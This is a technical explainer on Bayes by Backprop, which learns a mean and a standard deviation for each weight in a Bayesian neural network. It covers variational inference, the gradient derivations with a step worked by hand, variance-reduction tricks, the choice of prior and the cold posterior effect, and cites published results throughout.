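# Learning a standard deviation for every weight in a Bayesian neural network: how Bayes by Backprop works and what the learned uncertainties show

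## From a single value to a distribution for each weight

Bayes by Backprop is a method for training a neural network in which each weight, or adjustable number, has a probability distribution instead of a single value. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2015) introduced the method. Each distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, described by two trained numbers, its mean μ (the centre) and its standard deviation σ (the width). The paper's largest network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had 2.4 million weights and therefore 4.8 million trained numbers. Researchers have since used σ to choose which weights to delete and which to protect from further training. These uses make sense only if σ measures something relevant to the choice.

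### Networks, losses and weight decay

A neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixels of an image, passes it through layers of multiplication by weights and simple nonlinear steps, and produces an output. Blundell and colleagues treat that output as a probability distribution, P(y|x,w), which assigns a probability to each possible answer y given an input x and a full list of weights w. For digit classification, the output is ten probabilities that sum to one. For regression, it is a Gaussian around the predicted number.

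Ordinary training searches for the weights that make the observed answers most probable. The probability of the whole training set D under given weights w, written P(D|w), is called the likelihood. The loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so lower is better. An image adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network assigned its correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if that probability was 0.01. For a Gaussian output with a fixed standard deviation, the loss reduces to the squared error, apart from constants.

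Weights that fit the noise in the training examples also lower this loss, so most practitioners add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The same penalty arises from giving each weight w a Gaussian prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The negative logarithm of this prior is w²/(2s²) plus a constant, so finding the single most probable set of weights, given the prior and the data, means minimising the loss plus weight decay, with a heavier penalty when s is smaller.

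### The exact posterior

The most probable set of weights is still only one set. Bayes' rule gives a probability density to every possible set:

P(w|D) = P(D|w) P(w) / P(D)

The left-hand side is the exact posterior. Predicting with it would mean averaging the predictions of every possible network, weighted by each network's posterior probability. Blundell and colleagues compare this to an ensemble of uncountably many networks.

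The denominator, P(D), is hard to compute because it is an integral over all possible settings of the weights. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) explain in *Variational Inference: A Review for Statisticians* that for many models this integral has no closed form or takes exponential time to compute. Trying just ten values per weight in a network of 521 weights, tiny even by 1990s standards, would mean checking 10⁵²¹ combinations.

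The posterior's many separate peaks add to the difficulty. Swapping two hidden units (the intermediate elements of a network), along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Four hidden units have 24 such orderings. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives the general rule that weight settings have equal posterior density if they compute the same function and have equal prior probability, so every peak has copies elsewhere.

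One can still sample from the posterior without computing the integral. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did so for a small image classifier using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the distribution. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips, and their run on the CIFAR-10 image dataset took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They intended the method for studying the posterior, not for practical use.

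Sampling now requires much less computation. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that once each sampling run has a good starting point, the sampling takes about as long as the initial training did. The results they collect include image networks with 11 to 73 million weights and a language model with 8 billion, of which the sampler covered 218 million. Although they advocate sampling, they describe typical uses as involving millions of parameters, with only crude approximations feasible at billions. The objection that sampling takes too much computation, which motivated Bayes by Backprop, is therefore weaker than it was in 2015 for small and medium networks, though it still holds for the largest.

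### A trained approximation

Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions and adjusts its parameters until the chosen member, the variational posterior q, lies as close as possible to the exact posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = the average, over w drawn from q, of log q(w) − log p(w)

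The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If a codebook gives short codewords to values that are common under p, but the transmitted values come from q, then KL(q‖p) is the average extra length per value compared with a codebook built for q. The order of the distributions matters, since KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) generally differ.

Measuring the distance to an unknown posterior sounds circular, but a line of algebra removes the problem:

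KL(q‖exact posterior) = KL(q‖prior) − E_q[log P(D|w)] + log P(D)

E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. P(D) does not depend on q, so we can drop it when optimising q. The other two terms form the variational objective. One grows as q moves away from the prior, and the other falls as networks drawn from q fit the data better.

Bayes by Backprop takes q from the mean-field family, in which the weights are independent. If the data fix the sum of two weights fairly well but constrain their difference only weakly, the exact posterior is a long diagonal ridge when plotted with one weight on each axis. A mean-field Gaussian is an ellipse that can stretch along either axis but cannot tilt, so the best fit lies inside the ridge and does not cover its full length. *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a two-variable example in which the mean-field solution has the right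 means but a variance of 1/2 for each variable. The exact variance is 2/3, and the variables have a correlation of −1/2 that the approximation leaves out.

This loss is accepted because a table of all pairwise covariances among 2.4 million weights would need almost three trillion entries. Using a Gaussian also restricts q to one peak, although the exact posterior has many. According to *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024), a single-peaked q can settle between equivalent peaks, at weights that predict worse than those at any of the peaks.

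Two more quantities, precision and curvature, come up whenever people interpret σ. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a σ of 0.1 means a precision of 100 and a σ of 0.01 means a precision of 10,000. Curvature is the second derivative of the loss with respect to a weight. The higher it is at the weight's best value, the more a small change in the weight raises the loss. MacKay linked the two in a 1991 conference paper, *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*. Close to the best weights, the posterior is roughly Gaussian and the inverse of its curvature matrix gives the error bars, so high curvature means a narrow error bar.

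To make a prediction after training, one draws a complete set of weights from q, runs the network, repeats this several times and averages the outputs, so using ten sampled networks takes ten runs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), lists the drawbacks as twice the learnable parameters and significant overhead in both training and prediction.

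### From noisy weights to Bayes by Backprop

The idea of giving each weight its own mean and variance began in work on compression. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp wanted networks to generalise from very little data. They proposed limiting the information in each weight by adding Gaussian noise and learning the noise level during training. For networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs, they could compute the expected squared error exactly using lookup tables.

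In their one experiment, they trained a network with 521 weights on only 105 cases to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. Its squared error, relative to always guessing the mean, was 0.286, against 0.317 for carefully tuned weight decay. This is a slight gain on one task, and they called the results preliminary. The solution with the lowest total loss made every weight except the output bias equal and negative, and it predicted no better than guessing the mean. To avoid it, they began training with the loss term for the weights at a twentieth of its full size and raised it in stages.

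They also acknowledged an objection to the independence assumption. MacKay had told them that covariances between weights were significant in networks trained in the ordinary way. They replied that training the noise along with the weights would push the noise towards independence, because the objective penalizes correlated noise more than it should. They were still running simulations to check this when they published.

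Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), removed the restriction to simple architectures by drawing random weights from q during training and averaging over them. He tested a recurrent network of 139,536 weights on TIMIT, a speech benchmark. It misrecognised 27.1% of phonemes with plain maximum-likelihood training, 24.7% with one fixed noise level for all weights, and 23.8% with trained variances and the same kind of prior. Most of the improvement over maximum likelihood therefore came from something other than the individual variances. His gradients for those variances were biased. The correct gradient requires the curvature of the loss at each weight, but Graves used the square of the first derivative instead, which is exact only when the network models the data perfectly.

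Blundell and colleagues removed that substitution. They wrote each sampled weight as its mean plus σ times a random draw, so ordinary backpropagation gives unbiased gradients for both the mean and σ. They also estimated the KL term from the same samples, so they didn't need a formula for it and could use priors other than a Gaussian. On MNIST, the method's error rate was comparable to that of dropout, a then-popular technique that switches off random units during training.

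### Why an uncertain weight is cheap to describe

The variational objective can also be understood through the compression problem behind the 1993 paper. A sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a trained network and then a list of corrections to its outputs. The best network minimises the total length of the message.

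Weight decay is a crude version of this scheme, in which the sender transmits every weight to the same fine tolerance. Hinton and van Camp objected that this wastes bits, since many weights could be quite imprecise without much effect on the predictions. In their scheme, the sender uses a string of random bits to pick an exact value for each weight from q, then encodes that value using the prior. The receiver decodes the weights and applies the corrections to recover the full training set, then reruns the learning algorithm to get the same q and works out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so they are subtracted from the message length. The net number of bits needed for a weight is exactly the KL divergence from q to the prior. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this "bits-back" argument to Wallace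 in 1990.

If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 takes no bits to send, because q equals the prior. The same weight takes 2.6 bits at σ = 0.1 and 5.9 bits at σ = 0.01. A larger σ therefore saves bits on the weight, but it also makes the outputs noisier and the list of corrections longer. Training balances the two, so a weight ends up about as imprecise as it can be without hurting the fit to the data too much. In Graves's speech network, the average weight took 0.53 bits.

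### Three meanings of "reliable"

Whether one can rely on a weight with a small σ depends on what "rely" means, and the literature uses at least three meanings.

A weight may be reliable in the sense that the data determine its value precisely. MacKay's paper contains a measure of this, λ/(λ+α), which lies between 0 and 1, where λ is the curvature that the data contribute and α is the precision of the prior. With α = 1, a curvature of 99 gives 0.99, so the value comes almost entirely from the data, while a curvature of 0.1 gives 0.09, so it comes almost entirely from the prior. The measure strictly applies to independent directions among the weights, which may not correspond to single weights. Of the three meanings, this is the closest to what σ could measure, provided the mean-field approximation does not distort it too badly.

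Or a weight may be important, meaning that the output would be worse without it. Graves took the number of bits needed to encode a weight as an indication of its importance to the network, but a weight can need many bits without being important. The example with μ = 0 and σ = 0.01 needs 5.9 bits because the data determine its value very precisely, but that value is zero, so deleting the weight would change almost nothing. Graves's rule for deleting weights compares |μ| with σ and would remove it.

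The most demanding meaning is that the weight's value is correct, but it is doubtful that a single weight has a correct value. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) studies two changes, reordering units and rescaling weights, that alter the weights but leave the network's function identical. Izmailov and colleagues found further evidence when they compared independent sampling runs using a diagnostic that is close to 1 when the runs agree. On CIFAR-10, it was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities but very large for some individual weights, so the runs disagreed about those weights even though their predictions largely agreed. Any posterior, exact or approximate, also takes the training data as given, so enough wrongly labelled images would produce small standard deviations around weights that reproduce the wrong labels.

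## How the mean and standard deviation are trained

The variational objective follows from the definition of the KL divergence and Bayes' rule. The definition gives

KL(q‖exact posterior) = E_q[log q(w) − log P(w|D)]

By Bayes' rule, log P(w|D) = log P(D|w) + log P(w) − log P(D). Substituting this and leaving out the constant log P(D) gives the objective, F for short:

F = KL(q‖prior) − E_q[log P(D|w)]

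The divergence from q to the exact posterior is F + log P(D). A divergence cannot be negative, so −F can never exceed log P(D), the log evidence. Many papers therefore call −F the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and maximise it.

F still contains averages over every possible setting of the weights. Bayes by Backprop estimates them from random draws. For one draw w from q, the estimate is

f = log q(w) − log P(w) − log P(D|w)

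and the average of f over many draws is F.

### One training step

The program stores μ and ρ for each weight and computes σ = log(1 + exp ρ), which is positive whatever the value of ρ. Blundell and colleagues then repeat these steps:

1. Draw a number ε for each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Set w = μ + σε.
3. Run the network with these weights, compute f, and use ordinary backpropagation to find ∂f/∂w.
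4. Compute Δμ = ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ and Δρ = (∂f/∂w) · ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
5. Subtract αΔμ from μ and αΔρ from ρ, where α is the learning rate.

One backward pass provides the gradients for both updates. A small increase in μ increases w by the same amount, so the gradient for w applies to μ unchanged. A small increase in σ changes w by ε times as much, and the factor 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)) converts a change in ρ into a change in σ. The gradients also include the terms ∂f/∂μ and ∂f/∂ρ because log q(w) depends on μ and ρ directly as well as through w.

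The gradient is unbiased: its average over many draws is the true gradient of F. This depends on writing w as μ + σε in step 2, which puts all the randomness into ε, whose distribution never changes. F is then an average over a fixed distribution, so its derivative is the average of the derivatives. If the program drew w directly from q, changing μ or σ would also change which values came up, and differentiating f at the drawn value would miss that effect. The proof also covers distributions other than the Gaussian, as long as w is a differentiable function of the trained parameters and some fixed noise.

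An unbiased gradient estimate can still be far from the true gradient on any one draw. Blundell and colleagues tried averaging 1, 2, 5 or 10 draws per step on MNIST. In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025), Wenger, Coker and colleagues found that a single draw is enough if the learning rate is small, but that training is unstable if it is not. The smaller learning rate hurt performance for a fixed number of steps, but longer training or momentum made up the difference. Their objective leaves out the KL term, so the result applies only partly to Bayes by Backprop.

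### A step worked by hand

As an example, we use a network with one weight, w, that predicts w times its input. The weight's distribution has μ = 0.5 and ρ = −3, so σ ≈ 0.0486. The training set is a single example with input 2 and target 1, the output noise has variance 1, and the prior on w is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose the draw is ε = 1.2. Then w = 0.5 + 0.0486 × 1.2 ≈ 0.558, and the prediction is 1.117, which is too high by 0.117.

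The negative log-likelihood is ½(2w − 1)² plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to w is 2(2w − 1) ≈ 0.233. This is the likelihood's contribution to the gradient for μ. For ρ, we multiply this derivative by ε = 1.2 and by 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.0474, which gives 0.013.

The KL contribution to the gradient comes from log q(w) − log P(w). The prior term, −log P(w), is w²/2 plus a constant, so its derivative with respect to w is w = 0.558. The other term, log q(w), is −log σ − ε²/2 plus a constant. Since ε is fixed once drawn, this term adds nothing to the gradient for μ and adds −1/σ ≈ −20.58 to the gradient for σ. The KL contribution is therefore 0.558 for μ and (0.558 × 1.2 − 20.58) × 0.0474 ≈ −0.944 for ρ.

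| Gradient for | Likelihood | KL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.233 | 0.558 | 0.792 |
| ρ | 0.013 | −0.944 | −0.931 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, μ falls from 0.5 to 0.492 and ρ rises from −3 to −2.991, which raises σ from 0.0486 to 0.0490. This model is simple enough to solve exactly, and its posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.447, so both μ and σ have moved toward the exact values.

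The likelihood gradient for μ in this step comes entirely from the random draw of ε. The mean, μ = 0.5, already predicts the target perfectly, so the true gradient is zero. A draw of ε = −1.2 would have given −0.233. The KL gradients also depend on the draw, but with a Gaussian prior one can compute them exactly, which here gives 0.5 for μ and −0.974 for ρ. Blundell and colleagues found that the exact version performed neither better nor worse than the sampled one.

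Each training example adds its own likelihood gradient, but there is only one KL term for the whole dataset. Each training step uses a minibatch, a small group of examples, so the KL term has to be divided among the minibatches. The next section explains how.

### Why the gradient for σ is noisy

The gradient of the likelihood term with respect to σ is its gradient with respect to w multiplied by ε. Since ε averages zero, this product has a non-zero average only if ε and the gradient for w are correlated. They are correlated in the one-weight example, because a positive ε makes the prediction too high and the gradient positive, while a negative ε makes the prediction too low and the gradient negative. The product is therefore positive in both cases.

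If the unit instead has 1,000 inputs of equal size, each with its own weight and the same σ, and the means fit the target exactly, the error depends on the sum of 1,000 random draws. Any single ε has little influence on that sum, so the gradient for one σ changes sign from one sample of the weights to the next. Its standard deviation is about 32 times its average, compared with 1.4 times for the single weight.

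Larger minibatches help less than one would expect. The usual practice is to draw one set of weights per minibatch, so every example in it shares the same errors. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, split the variance of the estimated log-likelihood into two parts. For a training set of N examples and a minibatch of M, it is

N² × [Var(Lᵢ)/M + (M − 1)/M × Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ)]

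where Lᵢ is the log-likelihood of example i. The variance part shrinks as M grows, but the covariance part does not. Drawing separate weights for each example would remove the covariance, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units would then need a million random numbers per example.

The local reparameterisation trick draws the sum that enters each unit instead of drawing the weights. The weights are independent Gaussians, so this sum is also Gaussian. For a unit with inputs aᵢ, it has mean Σaᵢμᵢ and variance Σaᵢ²σᵢ². Each unit therefore takes only one random number, and the layer takes a thousand per example instead of a million. In the 1,000-input example above, a single random number then determines the error, and the standard deviation of the gradient for σ drops from 32 times its average to 1.4 times.

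The measured gains in a full network were smaller. Kingma and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, using a related method in which the noise on each weight is proportional to its size. With minibatches of 1,000, they recorded these variances for the top layer's gradients:

| How the noise is drawn | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One weight draw per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
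| Separate weight draw per example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 |

The trick cut the variance by a factor of about six early in training and between three and four later. Each epoch (one pass through the training data) took 7.4 seconds with the trick, compared with 1,635 seconds with separate weight draws. That 200-fold speed-up is relative to a very slow alternative, so it doesn't show how the trick compares in speed with the usual single draw per minibatch.

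### Flipout

Local reparameterisation is exact only for fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same noisy weights at many positions in an image, so the sums at those positions are not independent. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) also works for convolutional and recurrent networks. It draws one matrix of weight noise for the whole minibatch, then flips the signs of its entries in a different random pattern for each example. Gaussian noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the flipped matrix has the same distribution as the original and the gradient remains unbiased.

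Each sign pattern is the product of two random vectors of +1s and −1s, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore needs only 2,000 random signs per example. Using these patterns requires a second matrix multiplication, which roughly doubles the computation in each step.

With shared noise, the variance of the gradients stopped falling somewhere between minibatches of 100 and 1,000 examples, whereas with Flipout it kept falling in proportion to the minibatch size up to the largest Wen and colleagues tried, about 8,000. They then trained two MNIST networks by Bayes by Backprop with minibatches of 8,192. Flipout needed about a third as many iterations, but each took more computation, so training was 1.5 times faster. On the fully connected network it did about as well as local reparameterisation. The benefit depends on large minibatches,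 because Flipout is no different from ordinary sampling with a single example, and with small minibatches the doubled computation could easily outweigh the gain.

Another way to reduce the noise is to use fewer parameters for the standard deviations. In *The k-tied Normal Distribution*, Swiatkowski, Roth and colleagues (2020) arranged each layer's trained σ values in a matrix and found that the product of two thin matrices closely approximated it. Training the two thin matrices instead reduces the number of σ parameters in a 1,000 × 1,000 layer from a million to about 4,000. Each parameter receives gradient information from many weights. This made the gradients less noisy relative to their size, and training sometimes converged faster, with similar predictive performance.

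Theory suggests that a large number of weights need not in itself make training slow. Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Dimension-Independent Convergence of Mean-Field Black-Box Variational Inference*, proved that for a mean-field Gaussian the number of training steps needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables. In the best earlier guarantee for a Gaussian with all correlations, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of variables. However, their proof assumes a posterior with a single, well-behaved peak, which neural networks do not have, and an optimiser that adjusts σ directly rather than through a nonlinear function such as log(1 + exp ρ).

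Researchers are still looking for better optimisers for mean-field objectives. *Scalable Mean-Field Variational Inference via Preconditioned Primal-Dual Optimization* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports faster convergence than existing stochastic methods. Its results are for a mixture of Gaussians and a dataset of gene activity in tissue, not for neural networks.

### The starting value of σ

Before training, one has to choose a starting σ, usually by setting every ρ to the same number. In an ordinary network, a common rule gives the initial weights a variance of about one over the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, that is a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a starting σ of 0.1 would add noise about three times as large as the weights.

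Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019) studied what happens when σ is too large in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*. A draw from a Gaussian over D weights typically lies about σ√D from the means, so with a million weights and σ = 0.1 the distance is about 100. Two draws are about as far from each other and can give very different gradients. In a convolutional layer with 512 channels, the variance of the initial gradients rose steeply once σ passed about 0.3. With a prior of standard deviation 1, the KL term alone would push σ to 1, well above that level.

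They observed the same effect during a training run on retinal photographs, which started from very small σ values. After about 150 epochs, accuracy on the training images began to fall although the variational objective was still improving. By then σ had grown and the likelihood gradients had become much noisier, so the optimiser improved the KL term but worsened the fit. They also tried 86 randomly chosen training configurations on a smaller version of the task. With a mean-field Gaussian, 82% did barely better than guessing and 11% reached good accuracy. With their alternative distribution, which keeps draws closer to the means, 39% did barely better than guessing and 44% reached good accuracy.

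These results show that noise and failure occur together, but not that the noise causes the failure. An experiment in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) makes the causal link more plausible. It used the same mean-field Gaussian but sampled only weights near the means, which makes the gradient biased but less noisy. Despite this bias, the method outperformed correct training that started at σ = 0.12.

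Most practitioners therefore start with a small σ. *Layer Adaptive Node Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) starts ρ at −6, which makes σ about 0.0025 and keeps the sampled weights close to ordinary initial values. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which builds each weight matrix from two smaller ones, recommends starting σ at 0.1 or 0.01 times the typical size of the initial means.

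A very small σ causes a different problem, because it can take a long time to grow. The KL gradient for ρ stays close to −1 for any small σ, as in the worked example. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, and with the KL term divided evenly among the minibatches, ρ rises by only about 0.001 per epoch. Going from −6 to −3 would take about 3,000 epochs, even with no opposing gradient from the likelihood. Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each step, can raise ρ much faster. But if training ends early, the final σ may still depend more on its starting value than on the data.

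Some researchers deliberately stop training early. A common method is to train the means first as an ordinary network, then add tiny variances and stop before the variances grow much. On the full retinal task, this raised the mean-field network's score from 63.6% to 93.9%, where guessing scores 50%. Farquhar and colleagues objected that the result is close to an ordinary network with fixed weights, and that its q no longer counts as an approximate posterior. Good predictions from such a network are therefore not evidence that its σ values are meaningful.

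A good starting point may not be enough to solve the problem. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) reports state-of-the-art results for its time on CIFAR-10, using a mean-field Gaussian with a large convolutional network called VGG16. But that experiment also phased in the KL term gradually, so the starting point may not fully explain the results. In *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021), neither very small starting variances nor pretrained means made much difference to the results.

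### Predictions and cost

Instead of averaging the outputs of sampled networks, one can set every weight to its mean and run the network once, but this discards information about uncertainty. In the one-weight example, with σ still at 0.0486, using the mean weight gives a prediction of 1 for an input of 2 and 10 for an input of 20. Sampled networks give the same predictions on average, with standard deviations of about 0.1 and 1, respectively.

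Sampling the weights may make predictions only slightly more accurate than using their means. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals, 2017) applied Bayes by Backprop to a language model that predicts the next word of a text. The model's results improved with more samples but were not significantly better than those from the means. The two methods were also close on a test of uncertainty, in which the researchers reversed the word order of the test text and measured how much less certain the model became. The increase in uncertainty was about 0.67 units per word with ten samples and slightly under 0.65 with the means. A language model already outputs probabilities, so its predictions can reflect uncertainty without any sampling.

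The case for sampling is clearer in the regression demonstration from the original 2015 paper. Blundell and colleagues generated noisy points from the curve

y = x + 0.3 sin(2π(x + ε)) + 0.3 sin(4π(x + ε)) + ε

where ε is now a small Gaussian disturbance. They trained an ordinary network and a Bayes by Backprop network on these points and plotted the median prediction with the range containing the middle half of the predictions. Where there were no training points, the ordinary network followed one particular curve with almost no spread. The range from Bayes by Backprop widened, because many different curves fit the observed points and the sampled networks continued them differently. This is the behaviour one would want, but the evidence is a pair of plots for a problem with one input. The plots show that the uncertainty grows away from the data, not whether it grows by the right amount.

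On MNIST, each iteration of Bayes by Backprop took about twice as long as one with dropout, and the method needed about 600 epochs to reach a lower test error than dropout. Fortunato and colleagues' language model trained at 0.7 times the speed of the original. The gap was wider on the retinal images, where Farquhar and colleagues measured 16 minutes per epoch for the mean-field network and 5.6 minutes for a dropout network with the same number of parameters.

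## The KL term and the prior

With a Gaussian prior, the KL term has an exact formula. For one weight with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σp, it is

KL = ln(σp/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2σp²) − 1/2

The weights are independent under both q and the prior, so the KL term for the whole network is the sum of these costs.

The μ² part is weight decay again and pulls the mean towards zero. The ln(σp/σ) part pushes σ up, because it grows without limit as σ shrinks, and the σ²/(2σp²) part pushes σ down. They balance at σ = σp. When σ is far below σp, the logarithm dominates, and each halving of σ adds about 0.69 to the KL term.

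If the likelihood doesn't depend on a weight, for instance because the weight multiplies a pixel that is black in every image, only the KL term acts on it. Training then moves the weight to μ = 0 and σ = σp, where its contribution to the KL term is zero. Its final σ is therefore just the prior width the researcher chose. The KL term can also switch off whole hidden units in this way.

A weight that does affect the predictions settles between the prior and the data. If the loss is roughly quadratic around the weight's best value w*, with curvature λ, then setting the derivatives of the objective to zero gives

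1/σ² = 1/σp² + λ and μ = λw*/(λ + 1/σp²)

In the one-weight example, where λ = 4, w* = 0.5 and σp = 1, the formulas give the exact values μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.447.

### The two-Gaussian prior

A Gaussian prior pulls on each weight in proportion to its size, so it pulls hardest on large weights, including any that the network needs. Blundell and colleagues proposed a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian instead:

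P(w) = π N(w; 0, σ₁²) + (1 − π) N(w; 0, σ₂²)

N(w; 0, s²) is the density at w of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s², and π is the share of the wide component. All weights have the same π, σ₁ and σ₂. The values tried ranged from 0.14 to 1 for σ₁ and from 0.0003 to 0.0025 for σ₂.

The pull of a prior on a weight is the gradient of −log P(w). For a mixture of two Gaussians with π = 1/2, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.0025, the pull on a weight of 0.1 is 0.1, the same as from the wide Gaussian alone, because the weight lies far outside the narrow one. At 0.001 the narrow Gaussian dominates and the pull is about 160. The change happens at a weight of around 0.009. The prior therefore drives small weights towards zero but barely constrains larger ones.

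The KL term has no closed form with this prior, because it includes the average over q of the logarithm of a sum of two Gaussians. Training therefore uses the sampled estimate.

On MNIST the choice of prior made a large difference. Blundell and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 50,000 digits, used another 10,000 to choose the settings, and measured these error rates on the 10,000 test digits:

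| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

With a Gaussian prior, learning a σ for every weight brought no real improvement over ordinary training, and the error rose as the network grew. Switching to a mixture prior reduced the number of misclassified digits at 1,200 units from 204 to 132. That was only four fewer than dropout at the same size, and such a count would vary by about 11 by chance. The mixture prior also had 27 possible combinations of settings to choose from, which may have helped it.

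In later experiments, the shape of the prior mattered much less. Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and got similar performance from Gaussian, mixture and logistic priors. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared a Gaussian prior with three heavier-tailed priors (Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t). The comparison used several training methods, including Bayes by Backprop and IVON, a 2024 optimiser that learns a mean and variance per weight with about as much computation as Adam. For each method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped.

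These results do not quite contradict the 2015 table. None of the four priors has a separate narrow peak at zero, and Cheng and colleagues used convolutional networks, whereas the 2015 networks were fully connected. There is some evidence that the type of network matters. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) describe sampling experiments by Fortuin and colleagues in which heavy-tailed priors improved fully connected networks more than convolutional ones. But Cheng and colleagues report that the prior made little difference when Fortuin and colleagues used mean-field inference.

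### Dividing the KL term among minibatches

If an epoch has M minibatches and the program sums the log-likelihoods in each, the simplest rule, which Graves used, is to add KL/M to each minibatch's loss, so that the M losses add up to F. If the program averages the log-likelihood over examples instead, the correct divisor is N, the number of training examples, whatever the minibatch size.

Blundell and colleagues preferred an uneven division, in which minibatch i receives the fraction

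2^(M−i) / (2^M − 1)

The first minibatch gets just over half of the KL term, the second about a quarter and the tenth about a thousandth. The fractions still sum to one, and because each epoch splits the data at random, the expected total is still F. "Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" argues that the prior should have more influence in the first few minibatches, when the data have changed the weights only slightly, and less later. It reports that the scheme worked well but doesn't compare it with equal shares. Training on MNIST used about 391 minibatches per epoch, so the first received nearly 200 times an equal share, and the last 371 together received about a millionth of the KL term.

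A mistake in the scaling changes every σ that the data influence. If the program multiplies the KL term by a factor β, the formula for σ becomes

1/σ² = 1/σp² + λ/β

Take a weight with λ = 10,000 and σp = 1 in a network trained on 50,000 examples in 391 minibatches:

| Scaling of the KL term | β | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.01 |
| Whole KL term added to every minibatch's summed loss | 391 | 0.19 |
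| Whole KL term added to the average loss per example | 50,000 | 0.91 |
| KL term divided by M twice | 1/391 | 0.0005 |

As long as the data outweigh the prior, σ is approximately proportional to the square root of β. Under this approximation, changing β doesn't change the ranking of the weights by σ, so a mistake in β could make the values of σ meaningless but leave the ranking intact.

### Tempered and cold posteriors

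Researchers often change this balance on purpose, using a temperature T below 1. There are two ways to do it, which Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, writes as

log tempered posterior = (1/T) log P(D|w) + log P(w) + constant

log cold posterior = (1/T) [log P(D|w) + log P(w)] + constant

Tempering strengthens only the likelihood, whereas a cold posterior strengthens the prior by the same factor. With tempering at T = 0.1, each training example counts as if it appeared ten times. In variational training, this means multiplying the KL term by T, so β in the table above is a temperature.

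Cooling and tempering affect μ and σ differently. In the one-weight example, a cold posterior with T = 0.1 leaves μ at 0.4 and reduces σ from 0.447 to 0.141. Tempering with the same T reduces σ to 0.156 but also moves μ to 0.488, close to the value of 0.5 that fits the data best. For a weight that does not affect the likelihood, tempering leaves σ at σp, whereas cooling reduces it to about a third of σp. Aitchison shows that with a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is identical to a tempered one whose prior variance is multiplied by T, so the distinction matters only when the prior stays fixed.

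### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that Bayesian networks predict best at temperatures below 1, which they called the cold posterior effect. They used a sampling method rather than a mean-field Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, their image network predicted worse at T = 1 than the same network after ordinary training. Its predictions were much better below T = 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 they beat ordinary training. A network that judged whether film reviews were positive did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier variational papers had also multiplied the KL term by factors between 1/2 and 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

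In theory, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average if the prior and the likelihood are right and the computation is exact. Because it does not, at least one of these three assumptions must be wrong.

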